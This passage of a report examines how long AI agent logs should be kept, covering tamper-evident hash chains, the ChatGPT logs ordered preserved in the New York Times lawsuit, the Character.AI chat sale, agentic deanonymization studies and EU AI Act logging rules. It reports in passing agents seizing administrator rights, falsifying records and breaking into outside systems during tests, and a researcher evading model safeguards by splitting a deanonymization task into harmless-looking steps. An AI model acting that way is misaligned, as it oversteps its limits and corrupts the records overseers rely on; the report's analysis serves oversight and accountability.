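| Time | Six days over three visits | Eight weeks, extendable by mutual agreement | Weeks or months for a full investigation |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, almost all from one week | Include some from outside the period of the incidents | Complete transcripts or environments |
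| Staff | Researchers spoke with nine in some depth | May share confidential information | Interviews |
| Running the models | Main model unavailable | Not specified in Anthropic's summary | All models involved |
| Causes in training | Out of scope | Not specified in Anthropic's summary | A central question |

Access to transcripts from outside the incident period matters most here, because it lets METR look for a pattern itself instead of relying on the company's account of when the trouble began and ended. Anthropic also published the full transcript of its most worrying incident, so people who have no agreement with the company can check its analysis. It says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, though under the agreement an extension needs both sides' consent. The summary does not specify who decides what METR may publish, which was the most contentious issue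 at OpenAI. Anthropic's terms are better than OpenAI's, but they still depend on what the company chooses to offer.

METR's list is also a reason to keep more than transcripts. A transcript shows what an agent did, but finding out why requires the model version, a working copy of the test environment and the training records, some of them from months before the incident. These need not contain customers' conversations, so privacy is usually a weak reason to erase them early. Storage cost and trade secrecy are more likely objections to keeping them.

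### How a log becomes tamper-evident

By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster of machines that ran the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The researchers thought it unlikely that any agent had altered the old messages, but they couldn't rule it out. A tamper-evident log, which makes any later change or deletion detectable, would have let them check.

Such logs usually rely on a hash, a short string that a program computes from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the text except by guessing. In the appointment case, the insurer could chain three entries of its agent's log like this (the hashes are invented, and real ones are much longer):

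1. Entry 1 records the inbox search. Its hash is 4f1a.
2. Entry 2 records the cancellation and the reference number, and also stores 4f1a. The hash of the whole entry is 93c7.
3. Entry 3 records the message telling the patient that the job is done, and also stores 93c7. Its hash is b20e.
4. The insurer sends b20e to an outside party, such as a timestamping service, which notes when it arrived.

Suppose in June a manager changes the reference number in entry 2 to make the mistake look like the booking service's. The entry's hash is now 71d8, but entry 3 still contains 93c7, so a checker who recomputes the hashes will see the mismatch. The manager can fix this by writing 71d8 into entry 3, but that changes entry 3's hash, which then differs from the b20e that the outside party holds. Deleting entry 2 or inserting a new entry before it would cause the same mismatch.

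Depositing hashes with an outside party is essential if the insurer itself is the suspect. Otherwise, anyone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recompute every later hash without leaving any sign of the change in the log. If the insurer deposits a hash every midnight, someone can still rewrite the entries made since the last deposit. More frequent deposits narrow that gap with little loss of privacy, because the outside party receives only a meaningless string and never sees the log. A single deposit can also cover thousands of runs.

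If OpenAI had linked the board's messages in a hash chain and deposited the latest hash on 13 July, the researchers could have checked whether anyone had altered earlier messages between then and 20 July. They would have needed only the copy, the deposited hash and a few lines of code.

An Internet-Draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's technical standards, proposes a common format for agent audit trails that links records by hashes in this way. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which carries no endorsement from the IETF and lapses after about six months unless its author renews or replaces it. The proposed format may still change. A shared format would still let an investigator check different companies' logs with the same tools. If it required a time for every action, the investigator also wouldn't have to reconstruct missing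 times by hand.

### An intact chain of false entries

A hash chain can show that nobody changed an entry after it was written, but not that the entry was true when it was written. If the agent's program had recorded the wrong reference number in entry 2, the insurer would have chained the error, and every later check of the chain would still have passed. Chaining the records that OpenAI's agents falsified would likewise have preserved the false versions.

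A chain also can't reveal an action that never entered the log. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, where a setting had switched off the logging of flagged traffic, a chained list of flags would have been intact but empty. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the program numbers only what it records.

The best protection is a second record kept by someone else. The booking service has its own copy of the cancellation request, and an investigator can compare its reference number with the one in the insurer's log. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face used its own records of the attack to count about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face also reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues found support for that date in OpenAI's transcripts. An agent would have had to tamper with two companies' systems to create a consistent false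 account. This is an argument for keeping both sides' records of an outside action for similar periods, since a record can't be checked against one that has been deleted.

Logs are also more reliable if the agent cannot write to them. A separate program outside the agent's reach should record each tool call as it passes through. No outside program can confirm the reasoning trace in this way, and a chain can preserve the trace's exact wording but cannot make it more trustworthy. Blumenthal notes that OpenAI itself described GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September, as less monitorable, and he asks how changes in its design will affect records of agents' reasoning. If traces become less informative, there is less reason to store them for long and more reason to keep reliable records of actions.

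### Erasing content without breaking the chain

Making a log tamper-evident seems to conflict with deleting data from it. If the brother asks the insurer to erase the email about his biopsy, and entry 1 contains its text, removing the text changes the entry's hash, just as a forgery would.

The usual solution is to keep the content out of the chain. The insurer stores the email separately and puts only its hash in entry 1, next to the time and the type of action. When the insurer erases the email, the hash stays and the chain still verifies. The insurer then adds a marker to the end of the chain, recording what kind of content it removed, when, on whose authority and why. An auditor can no longer read the email but can see that it existed and was deleted openly, whereas a gap with no marker would be suspicious.

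Alternatively, the insurer can encrypt the email, chain the encrypted version and later destroy the key. This is convenient when copies sit on backup tapes that are hard to edit, since they all become unreadable at once. But if one key covers the whole run, the insurer cannot erase the brother's email without also losing the patient's own confirmation, which she might want as evidence. Using a separate key for each person avoids this, but somebody then has to work out whose information each passage contains before encrypting it. Destroying a key cannot be undone, so the insurer must first check that no legal hold applies.

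Neither method proves that the content is gone. A marker records only the insurer's claim that it deleted the email, and nobody can prove that no copy of a file or key survives. Independent auditors can inspect the deletion process and specialised hardware can make keys hard to copy, which raises confidence, but neither safeguard covers copies that other firms hold.

The hash that remains after the content is erased may be personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about a person whom someone could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. A hash of the content alone can make identification easy. If the erased content was a six-digit patient number, an employee could hash all million possibilities in about a second and see which one matched. To prevent this, whoever keeps the log can add a long random number to the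 content before hashing it, store that number with the content, and erase both together. Without the random number, nobody can use the hash to check whether a guess is correct.

Whether the hash is then legally anonymous depends partly on who holds it. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data stripped of direct identifiers are not necessarily personal data for every holder, because one may be able to identify the person when another can't. On that reasoning, the timestamping service that receives b20e almost certainly holds no personal data. But the insurer's entry 1 still has a time and a session identifier, and if these lead to the patient's account, the entry remains personal data however well the insurer has protected the hash. The insurer should therefore give the chain its own retention period, longer than that of the emails but not indefinite.

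If the patient saved a copy of the transcript and its random number, she could later use the leftover hash to prove that her copy was genuine, even though the insurer had erased its own. Her brother could then dispute the clinic's record without the insurer having to store his biopsy email for a year. A thief who stole the transcript and the number could prove the copy genuine just as easily.

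## ChatGPT logs in a lawsuit and Character.AI chats in a bankruptcy

A court can stop a company from deleting its records on schedule. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and on 13 May 2025 a judge ordered the company to keep all the ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. In the autumn of 2026 another chatbot company, Character.AI, went bankrupt and put its users' chats up for sale with the rest of its business. People had written to these chatbots for answers or companionship, but their messages ended up as evidence in one case and as an asset in the other.

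### The order to stop deleting

OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, but the order required it to keep deleted chats indefinitely. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order applied to the free version of ChatGPT, to the Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions, and to the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. It did not apply to the versions for large companies and universities, or to API customers with zero data retention.

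A user's protection therefore depended on the contract covering the service they used. If a hospital ran its assistant under zero data retention, OpenAI held none of the patient information entered into it. But if a patient typed the same symptoms into the free version of ChatGPT and then deleted the chat, OpenAI had to keep the deleted chat.

OpenAI called the demand "vastly overbroad" and said the publishers were only speculating that they would find something useful. But the publishers couldn't describe chats they had never seen, and nobody could recover the chats once OpenAI had erased them. Both arguments have some force. The publishers later accepted a sample of the logs, which suggests that preserving a sample might have been enough from the start.

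OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The company still stores a limited set from April to September 2025 because the publishers insist on it, but it no longer has to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Only a small, audited legal and security team can open the stored chats, and only to meet legal obligations. This is much better for the users than publication, but they had asked OpenAI to erase the chats.

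The set probably begins in April rather than May because chats that users deleted in mid-April had not yet been erased when the order arrived. Chats deleted much earlier were probably already gone.

### Twenty million conversations

The first dispute was over keeping the logs. The publishers also wanted to read some of them, to see how people use ChatGPT to produce outputs that allegedly infringe their copyrights. On 7 November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified logs, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) notes that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business, so the sample is probably no more than one log in a thousand.

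According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), OpenAI had itself proposed a sample of that size, but then wanted to search it and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. OpenAI argued that the other chats were irrelevant and that giving them to the publishers would invade the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

Judge Wang disagreed. She found that OpenAI had not explained how its users' privacy was at risk, given that it would de-identify the logs and that the court's protective order restricted who could see them and what they could do with them. She refused to reconsider on 2 December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decisions on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" the users' privacy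 against the relevance of the logs.

The judges seem right about relevance. To measure how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles, someone has to divide the number of chats in which it does so by the total number of chats, including chats unrelated to news. A search would have provided only the first number, and the publishers would have had to trust the defendant's choice of search terms.

OpenAI itself now uses the full sample for this purpose. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) describes a brief of 23 October in which the company says its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. Microsoft, another defendant, makes a similar argument from the 8.2 million conversations with its Copilot assistant it had to turn over. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright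 claims*, reports that 59,545 of them shared at least 16 words with the publishers' content. By a stricter measure, Microsoft found only 24 responses, apparently by coincidence the same number as in OpenAI's sample. The result depends heavily on the definition of copying, which is a good reason for both sides to work from the same logs.

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing tools that could search outputs for the publishers' content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which decides some or all of a case without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. Any company with a short retention period risks a similar accusation about deleted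 logs, because an opponent can suspect it of getting rid of evidence even if it erased records only because its schedule required it.

### Recognising people in de-identified conversations

Both judges relied on de-identification and the protective order together. De-identification looks weaker than it did in 2025, because AI agents have become good at working out who wrote a text.

The best tests of whether real conversations can be traced to the people in them use interviews rather than ChatGPT logs. On 4 December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which professionals told an AI interviewer how they use AI at work, after redacting some details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) focused on the 125 interviews with scientists. A language model picked out 24 that seemed to discuss published work, and an agent with web search then looked for matching publications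 and rated its confidence in each match. Li checked the most confident matches by hand and accepted six. Some of these were dissertations, which identify the interviewee outright because they have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. The models' safeguards did not prevent it, because Li had split the job into steps that each looked harmless.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested their own agent on 33 of the same scientists. It named 11, and nine of those names appear to be right. The researchers don't know for certain who gave the interviews, so they also tested the agent on people whose identities they knew. These were 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct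 identifiers and gave the agent a summary of each user's posts. It identified 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave up on nearly all the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 a profile.

Two later projects covered all 1,250 interviews. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) used Li's attack and kept 53 cases with verifiable evidence, though a few of these pointed to a small group rather than one person. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) found 43 matches, counting a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. They then had a model write 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people and tested whether 15 model configurations could name the subjects. Because they knew who each interview was based on, they could check every guess.

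| Experiment | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists' interviews that mention publications | Agent matches project descriptions to papers | 6 matched (25%) |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists' interviews | Agent searches the web from a profile of the speaker | 9 probably right (27%), 2 wrong |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News users | Same, after removal of direct identifiers | 226 right (67%), 25 wrong |
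| *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* | 1,250 interviews | Li's attack, keeping only verifiable cases | 53 matched (4.2%) |
| Wen and Li | 1,250 interviews | Repeated web searches, keeping only stable answers | 43 matched (3.4%) |
| Wen and Li | 822 synthetic interviews | Models with up to ten searches each | 47 to 48% right for the best five configurations |

For a court, the most useful result is Wen and Li's test of masking. They used a standard program to hide the names of people, places and organisations in 143 synthetic interviews, all of which at least one configuration had previously solved by identifying the right person. The average success rate of 12 configurations fell only from 75 to 62 per cent, and at least one configuration still identified the right person in 85 per cent of the interviews. The program had changed less than half a per cent of the characters,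 because the clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a job, a project and a span of years. Replacing such details with plausible false ones cut the average to 34 per cent. That might be acceptable for a research dataset, but invented facts make a log poor evidence.

The high rates in the table overstate the danger to an ordinary ChatGPT user. The people on Hacker News had chosen to link their real names, and the synthetic interviews describe people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. Even among these people, the models confidently identified professors far more often than actors (51 per cent against 6 per cent on average). The rate for the real interviews as a whole was about 4 per cent. Those interviews are long conversations about a person's work, while a chat may be a single question about a recipe. None of the researchers tested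 the 20 million logs.

But even a low rate matters in a collection of that size. If an attacker could recognise the user in one log out of a thousand (an invented figure), that would be 20,000 conversations. Running an agent on every log at Li's price would cost up to $10 million, which would deter most people. A cheaper first pass could filter out chats such as recipe requests, though, much as Li used a first model to filter out interviews that mentioned no publications. Finding one particular person's chats would be even easier, because the attacker would know what to look for.

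The protective order therefore protects users more than the de-identification does, because a judge can punish a lawyer or an expert who goes looking for names. The threat of punishment doesn't protect users from a thief, however, and each expert's copy is another one to steal. Somebody could also attach the wrong name to a leaked log. The person named might then be taken for the author of a stranger's confession, with no easy way to prove otherwise.

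De-identification also weakens with time. Li points out that more of the scientists may become recognisable as papers then under review are published, and that future models will search better. De-identified logs therefore need an erasure date, though companies often treat removing the names as permission to keep the rest for ever.

Li told Anthropic about the results the day after the interviews appeared. Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of their transcripts, and that it regarded the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The participants may not have understood how easily an agent could find them. The people whose chats are in OpenAI's 20 million logs had not agreed to take part in anything, so the redaction had to protect their privacy.

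### Character.AI puts its chats up for sale

Character.AI let people talk to invented characters, often for weeks or months, and stored every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. Some characters posed as therapists or doctors. Several US states had been investigating Character.AI since a 2024 lawsuit alleged that its chatbots had contributed to a child's suicide. On 12 October 2026, the company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware and sought to sell its assets. Two days later, 40 state attorneys general asked for privacy protections in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

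When users asked Character.AI's chatbot whether their conversations were private, it replied that nothing was shared without explicit permission, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a summary of court filings and news reports. But the privacy policy allowed Character.AI to transfer personal information if somebody bought the company. Character.AI had last updated that policy on 1 July 2026, when it was already looking for a buyer.

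The wording matters under US bankruptcy law. If the policy in force on the day of the filing forbids giving personal data to unaffiliated parties, the sale must either comply with the policy or get court approval after a hearing, with advice from an independent privacy ombudsman. Neither the ombudsman nor this hearing is needed if the policy permits the transfer, and Character.AI argued that its policy did. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, called the policy ambiguous and asked for an ombudsman and for earlier versions of the policy. One of these, from August 2025, already had a clause about disclosing "certain information" in a sale, so the July update may not have changed much. On 30 October the judge declined to require an ombudsman but strongly encouraged the company to consider one.

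This is a weak safeguard because a company writes its own privacy policy and can change it when it starts to run out of money. The rule also seems designed for simpler data. Its definition of personal information lists names, postal and email addresses, and telephone numbers, which fits a shop's customer list better than a year of conversations with a chatbot playing a therapist.

Disney bid first, offering $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, without any user data. In mid-November the company chose an opening bid for the app and its chats. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, puts that bid at $10 million. The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day.

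On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) sets out their case. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to registered minors. The chats included sexual conversations with children and adults, and talk of self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Each chat was linked to the user's profile and IP address, and in some cases to a risk score the company had given the user. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and it could pass the chats on to a new owner. The attorneys general asked the court to reject the bidder and the terms, and argued that any sale must leave out children's chats and other sensitive data.

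The judge nevertheless approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder the next day, once the company agreed to name its backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026).

### What the buyer receives

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values its bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash at $24.7 million. The buyer gets the brand, the website and apps, the AI models, and the accounts of adult users with their characters and chat histories, but not the accounts of users under 18 or the data associated with them. Disney gets its licence. The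 court plans to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month. The cash, which also pays for the brand and the models, comes to about $1.20 for each of the 21 million US accounts, a total that includes minors' accounts.

The company denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says the new owner will run the same platform and users will keep their chats. This is a fair point, because someone who has talked to the same character for a year may value the history more than anything else on the site. If the new owner only keeps the service going, it will use the chats for roughly the purpose users had in mind.

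Users need to know whether anything will hold the buyer to that purpose. The announcement describes Smirks and Pangs as committed to high privacy standards. But Character.AI's policy had told users that it did not sell personal information for money, so users have grounds to want more than a promise. The court could make the promise a condition of the sale, along with a duty to honour deletion requests.

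Excluding minors' chats from the sale meets one of the states' demands, but it works only if the company knows which users are minors. If a child signed up as an adult and the company never found out, the buyer would get that child's chats. The excluded chats would stay with a bankrupt company. Erasing them at once might be worse, because the states are still investigating and some families may need the chats to show what a chatbot told their child. It would be better to seal them under the court's supervision until those cases end.

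### How a record acquires a new purpose

People who asked ChatGPT for recipes did not intend to help a copyright expert calculate a rate, and a teenager who confided in a fictional doctor did not intend to add to a bankrupt company's assets. Neither company needed to plan these uses when it stored the chats. Any stored record can be used in such ways if it interests someone with legal power over the company or the money to buy it.

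A company's initial promises offer users limited protection. OpenAI had told users it would erase their deleted chats, but a court order overrode this. Character.AI's chatbot had promised not to share anything without permission, but the company's policy allowed a transfer. Users could not easily object, because they were not parties to the lawsuit and mostly depended on state officials to speak for them in the bankruptcy.

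The bankruptcy is more worrying than the lawsuit. In the lawsuit, two judges considered whether the logs were relevant, and the publishers received a sample without names under a protective order. In the bankruptcy, the company proposed to transfer whole chat histories, linked to profiles, with no limits on later use. Courts can evidently control the use of logs for a new purpose quite well when someone asks them to and they think it necessary.

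A ban on all new purposes would also be a mistake. Anthropic used its old test transcripts for an unplanned purpose when it searched them and found that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and the victims were better off for it. An investigator and a data buyer can want the same archive, and how much either can get depends on how long the company keeps it. If a company erases transcripts after thirty days, a buyer gets thirty days of them, and a litigant gets those plus whatever accumulates during the legal hold. If it keeps them for as long as the account exists, both may get years of transcripts.

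### How far chats resemble agent logs

The preservation order covered OpenAI's API, which many companies use to run agents, and did not distinguish between chats and agents. OpenAI therefore probably had to keep some agent logs too. A court, or a buyer in a bankruptcy, could treat an agent's log in much the same way as these chats.

Agent logs differ from chats mostly in ways that make them more sensitive. If the insurer in the appointment case went bankrupt, the buyer might receive the patient's request, both confirmation emails, the cancellation, and perhaps an access token that still opened her inbox. An employer, an insurer or a divorce lawyer would probably find a record of what an agent did in someone's name more useful than a chat, which records what the person said about their life and may be partly fiction, especially on a role-play site.

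It also contains the words of people like the brother, who never accepted the insurer's privacy policy and might not hear about a sale. The Character.AI auction protected children by leaving out the accounts of minors, but that rule wouldn't protect a child whose school emails are in the log of a parent's agent.

People in agent logs are probably easier to identify, too, because the logs are full of exact times, amounts and reference numbers that match records elsewhere, such as the clinic's bookings. None of the experiments used agent logs, so this is a prediction, and it won't hold for every log. The log of an agent that fixes software, for example, may contain very little about anyone.

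An advantage of agent logs over chats is that a court could often order disclosure of only the list of outside actions, not the conversations. The court in the ChatGPT case didn't have that option because the text of the answers was itself the evidence.

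## The EU's six-month minimum and the periods AI companies set

The judges in the chatbot cases could deal only with records that the companies still had. The EU's AI Act will soon require both the provider and the deployer of any system it treats as "high-risk" to keep the system's logs for at least six months. But most agents fall outside that class, and people have much longer than six months to bring many kinds of legal claim.

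### Three articles on logging

Article 12 requires providers to design high-risk systems that can record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's online copy of the text, *Article 12*. The records must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it once it is in use.

The article largely leaves the provider to choose which events to log. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a watch list. These systems must record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The article has no such list for hiring agents. Since it doesn't mention prompts, tool calls or reasoning traces, a provider could argue that times,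 scores and error codes are enough. As the appointment case showed, such a sparse log can record a harmful action as a success.

Even a fuller log may not be enough when people and an AI system share the work. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, and that a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls doesn't capture these causes. One example is the support worker who confirmed the cancellation without seeing a patient's name. A court might not read Article 12 so strictly, but the argument fits the provision's aim of letting people monitor the system in use.

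Providers, under Article 19, and deployers, under Article 26(6), must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and for longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless another EU or national law sets a different rule. The two articles use nearly identical wording, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. Financial institutions with their own governance rules keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

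Six months is therefore the minimum, and a deployer still has to work out how long its own system's purpose requires it to keep logs. If mistakes take a year to surface, six months of logs would be hard to defend as appropriate. The duty also covers only the logs a party controls. Under a zero data retention contract, the model's supplier may have no logs to keep, so the deployer has to store its own.

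### Which agents count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. Or its intended purpose may appear in Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education, policing and migration. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat that list as exhaustive. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

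Annex III covers agents that rank job applicants, but generally not agents that write software, book travel or explain a phone bill. It probably doesn't cover the appointment agent either, since it includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but not rescheduling a clinic visit. Sensitive content in a log doesn't make the system high-risk, so the Act would not require the insurer to keep the record that the brother needs.

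The Act also would not have required Anthropic to keep the transcripts of its break-ins. It generally exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, and the break-ins happened in tests.

A high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person approves each decision, because the European Commission looks at what the system is for. If one agent reads CVs, another compares them and a third writes the recommendation, the Commission would judge them together as one system. Systems that do narrow procedural or preparatory tasks can be exempt, but not if they profile people. Enzai, which sells AI governance software, reports that in the draft's hiring example, a tool that only sorts applications into preset categories may be exempt, but one that scores or ranks candidates is not.

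General-purpose agents are harder to classify because providers sell them for almost any use. Under the draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent screening CVs. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that it may set a high bar.

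If the Commission keeps this passage, the logging duty could reach many agents. A provider might then have to log a request for a recipe as carefully as a job application, or read the content to tell them apart. A provider can avoid this by excluding hiring in its advertising as well as its contract. An employer that uses the agent for hiring anyway may then legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

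### When the duty begins

None of these logging duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment published nine days earlier. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moves the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It does not change the wording of the three logging articles.

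The legislators blamed late technical standards and late national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company sells one copy of a hiring agent in November 2027, it can keep selling agents of the same design afterwards without the logging duty. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption's effect on agents is hard to predict because companies often replace the language model inside an agent, and the amendment doesn't settle whether that is a significant change. A regulator could reasonably decide that it is.

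The amendment also gives the Commission's AI Office five years to penalise infringements by the companies it supervises, including those that build both a general-purpose model and the system that runs on it. Such a company could lawfully erase a log after six months and face an investigation of the same run four years later. Investigators would not have the log, and neither would the company, which might need it to show that it had done nothing wrong.

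### An upper limit from privacy law

The GDPR sets no fixed maximum, but under its storage-limitation principle an organisation may keep data that identify people only for as long as its purposes require. The organisation must be able to justify the period and must tell people how long it is or how it decides.

The AI Act and the GDPR rarely conflict during the first six months, because the GDPR allows a company to keep data that another law requires it to keep. After that, the company needs its own reason to keep the logs. The AI Act's requirement to keep them for "at least six months" does not by itself justify keeping them for six years. A legal minimum can also be challenged in court. The Court of Justice once annulled an EU law that required telecom companies to keep call records.

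A hypothetical employer in Munich illustrates how a deployer might choose a retention period. It buys a newly released hiring agent that reads applications, scores them and drafts the rejections. On 10 January 2028, the agent ranks the candidates for a job. The employer keeps one woman in reserve until 1 August, then rejects her. She suspects that the agent lowered her score because she spent two years at home with a child.

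The AI Act doesn't specify when the six months begin. If they run from the day the agent wrote the entry, the employer may erase the ranking on 10 July, three weeks before the candidate learns that she was rejected. The employer should therefore count from its final decision on the vacancy, even if the Act allows it to count from the earlier date.

German equal-treatment law gives a rejected applicant two months to claim compensation in writing, which in this case means until 1 October. She then has three months from her written claim to sue, so until 1 January 2029 at the latest. If no claim arrives by 1 October, the main reason to keep her file is gone. If one does, the employer has to suspend deletion anyway.

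Keeping the records for six months after the decision, until 1 February 2029, covers both deadlines and leaves a month for the court to deliver the papers. The employer can defend that period under both laws. The employer should keep the scores, the agent's stated reasons, the criteria, the model version and the name of the recruiter who approved the rejection. It should also keep the other candidates' applications for the same period, because the rejected candidate can't show that the agent treated her worse without something to compare her application with.

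The employer and the provider also want to know whether the agent marks down other women with gaps in their CVs. They need results from many vacancies to check this, but they can run the check every few months and keep only the totals. If the agent searches the web for applicants, the employer would do better to leave the search results out of the log than to plan to delete them early, because the six-month minimum arguably applies to everything in the log.

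How long to keep the logs depends on the country. An applicant in France has five years to sue for discrimination, so the same employer's Paris office would have a reason to keep a sealed copy for much longer. The AI Act doesn't remove this difference, and a company that sets one period for all of Europe will probably keep logs longer than it should in Munich or delete them too early in Paris.

Most mid-sized companies have a retention policy, but they often cannot prove that it covers a particular AI system or that anybody knows how to retrieve its logs, according to Sharma's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, which describes assessments of about a dozen organisations. Sharma does such assessments for a living, so he has some interest in finding gaps, but an employer can easily check by asking its staff to produce the log entry for one rejected applicant.

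### Claims that arrive after the log has gone

People injured by an agent have far longer to sue than a rejected applicant in Germany. The EU's Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has three years to sue after learning about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

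Suppose the insurer in the appointment case put its agent on the market in January 2027, and the agent cancelled the brother's biopsy follow-up on 26 March. In 2030 a doctor tells the brother that the missed appointment allowed a tumour to grow, and he learns that a defect in the agent caused the cancellation. He could sue until 2033. With a thirty-day retention period, the insurer would have erased the log in April 2027. Even if the six-month minimum applied to this agent, the insurer could have erased the log in September 2027.

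The directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case, but much of that help depends on records. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to do so, or if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks the legally required means to log its operation.

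A provider that never built the logging required by Article 12 is therefore in a worse position than one that kept the logs for six months and then erased them on schedule. The second provider apparently has nothing at its disposal to disclose. The claimant can still use another rule, though meeting its conditions is much harder than citing a log entry. Under that rule, the court presumes a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

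Erasing the log can also hurt the provider. If the court presumes a defect, the provider has to rebut the presumption, and the erased log might have shown that the agent sent the right reference number and the booking service mixed it up.

It would still be wrong to keep every log for ten years. Nearly all runs injure nobody, and a company would struggle to justify storing millions of people's emails because one of them might sue. The AI Act's ten-year rule for design records is more sensible, because those records contain little about individual users. Under Article 18, the provider of a high-risk system must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. In 2030 the brother would mainly lack the log line showing that the agent cancelled his appointment, and the insurer could have given him a copy when he first complained.

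The rejected candidate in Munich can't use the directive, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss.

### Longer periods in American law

Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep the inputs and outputs of automated-decision systems for four years, along with applications and other personnel records. The four years start when the record is created or the employment decision is made, whichever is later, which avoids the problem of the late rejection in Munich.

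The period also corresponds to the time people have to complain. An applicant in California generally has three years to complain to the state's Civil Rights Department and, once the department issues a notice, one more year to sue. Basing the period on these deadlines is better than picking a round number, but it keeps every unsuccessful applicant's data on file for four years, even if the applicant never considers complaining.

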